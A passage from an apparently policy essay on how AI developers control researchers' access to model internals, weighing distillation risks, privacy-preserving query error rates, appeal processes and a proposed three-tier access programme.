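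The error depends on how much of Leila's activity the system hides and on whether all the questions arrive together. For questions about the fraction of records with some property, the main results are:

| What the system hides | When the questions arrive | Error shrinks in proportion to | Rough error with a million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of her questions | In one batch | 1/√n | 0.1% |
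| One of her questions | One at a time | 1/n^(2/5) | 0.4% |
| All of her questions | In one batch | 1/n^(1/3) | 1% |

The last column leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so real errors would be larger. The first result is close to the best possible even for a system that ignores analyst privacy, so hiding one question reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The version for questions that arrive one at a time assumes the list is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an analyst who chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, as most researchers do.

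No comparable method exists for activations. More importantly, the laboratory reads every question to answer it, so analyst privacy would keep Leila's plans from a competitor with false accounts but not from the laboratory. An independent organisation could run the server and pass on only total usage and evidence of abuse, but the laboratory would have to trust it with the weights. A simpler precaution would be to keep the logs with a security team that may not share them with the staff who respond to research critical of the laboratory.

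### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to accept some of these burdens on researchers. Anthropic argues that distilled models can approach the abilities of the best models without comparable safeguards, which would endanger the public as well as Anthropic's business. Its main example is GLM-5.3. It says Zhipu distilled the model's cyber capabilities from leading American models. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. That assessment supports the claim that the model is dangerous, but doesn't establish how much of its ability came from distillation.

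The controls also cost developers money. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports an estimate by the newspaper *Vedomosti*, based on Anthropic's stock market filings. Users who broke the access rules may have brought the company $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5–7% of its revenue. If the estimate is right, Anthropic gives up a lot of income by blocking these users, but it had also been earning that income while it looked for violations.

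Some restrictions protect users, including academics. Claude's reasoning can contain private information, so showing it only to linked accounts keeps a leaked transcript from exposing that information. This especially helps academics whose prompts include interviews or medical notes.

Caution is most justified where a mistake is permanent. A laboratory can approve Leila a month late, but it can't retrieve gradients it gave to a thief. This justifies careful checks before the most revealing kinds of access, but not long waits for answers that reveal very little, or bans without appeal, which mainly save staff time. The benefit of the controls may also be temporary, since Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

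### Remedies and what they would cost

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers for good-faith safety work. A developer could rely on trusted outside bodies, such as universities, to decide who qualifies, and would give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), adds standard reports for flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. These proposals would protect people who test ordinary products, but they wouldn't give anyone a larger query budget, and developers would still have to distinguish researchers from distillers posing as researchers.

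An independent body can't reject a critic to spare the developer embarrassment, but it may be slow, as the EU's 80 working days suggest. The developer could make the first decision itself within, say, 20 working days and let applicants appeal to the independent body if it refuses them or misses the deadline. A missed deadline shouldn't automatically give applicants access to gradients, because an attacker could submit hundreds of applications and wait for the reviewers to fall behind.

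A small programme could afford to handle appeals. The 40 groups have almost 150,000 queries between them, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 150 wrongful blocks. If the groups spread their queries over a year, that is about three a week. One employee could review them, refund the charges and restore the queries to the researchers' budgets. A rate of 5% would produce about 7,500 wrongful blocks, or 30 per working day, which would take a small team to review. When the laboratory suspends an account, it could stop new queries but preserve the researcher's files and remaining budget while it investigates. Preserving them would pose no risk to the laboratory, and an innocent researcher could resume where she left off.

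Matching the checks to the risk would help the largest number of people. A programme might have three tiers:

| Access | Check | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Published activations for a fixed set of sentences | None | Immediate |
| Activations for a researcher's own sentences | Identity and a short research plan | Two weeks |
| Gradients and full output scores | Full vetting and an institution's signature | Two months |

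The public tier would help people without an institution or an accepted document, and it could reach researchers in countries where the developer doesn't sell its products, if export law allowed it. It would also provide a reliable common dataset for replications. But published answers count against the global budget. If the laboratory in the running example published 50,000 answers, each group's own allowance would fall from 3,749 queries to 2,499. Every group would have far more data than before but could choose a third fewer queries itself. This would help a group that wants to compare methods on the same sentences, but a group that studies an unusual language might find nothing useful in the public set.
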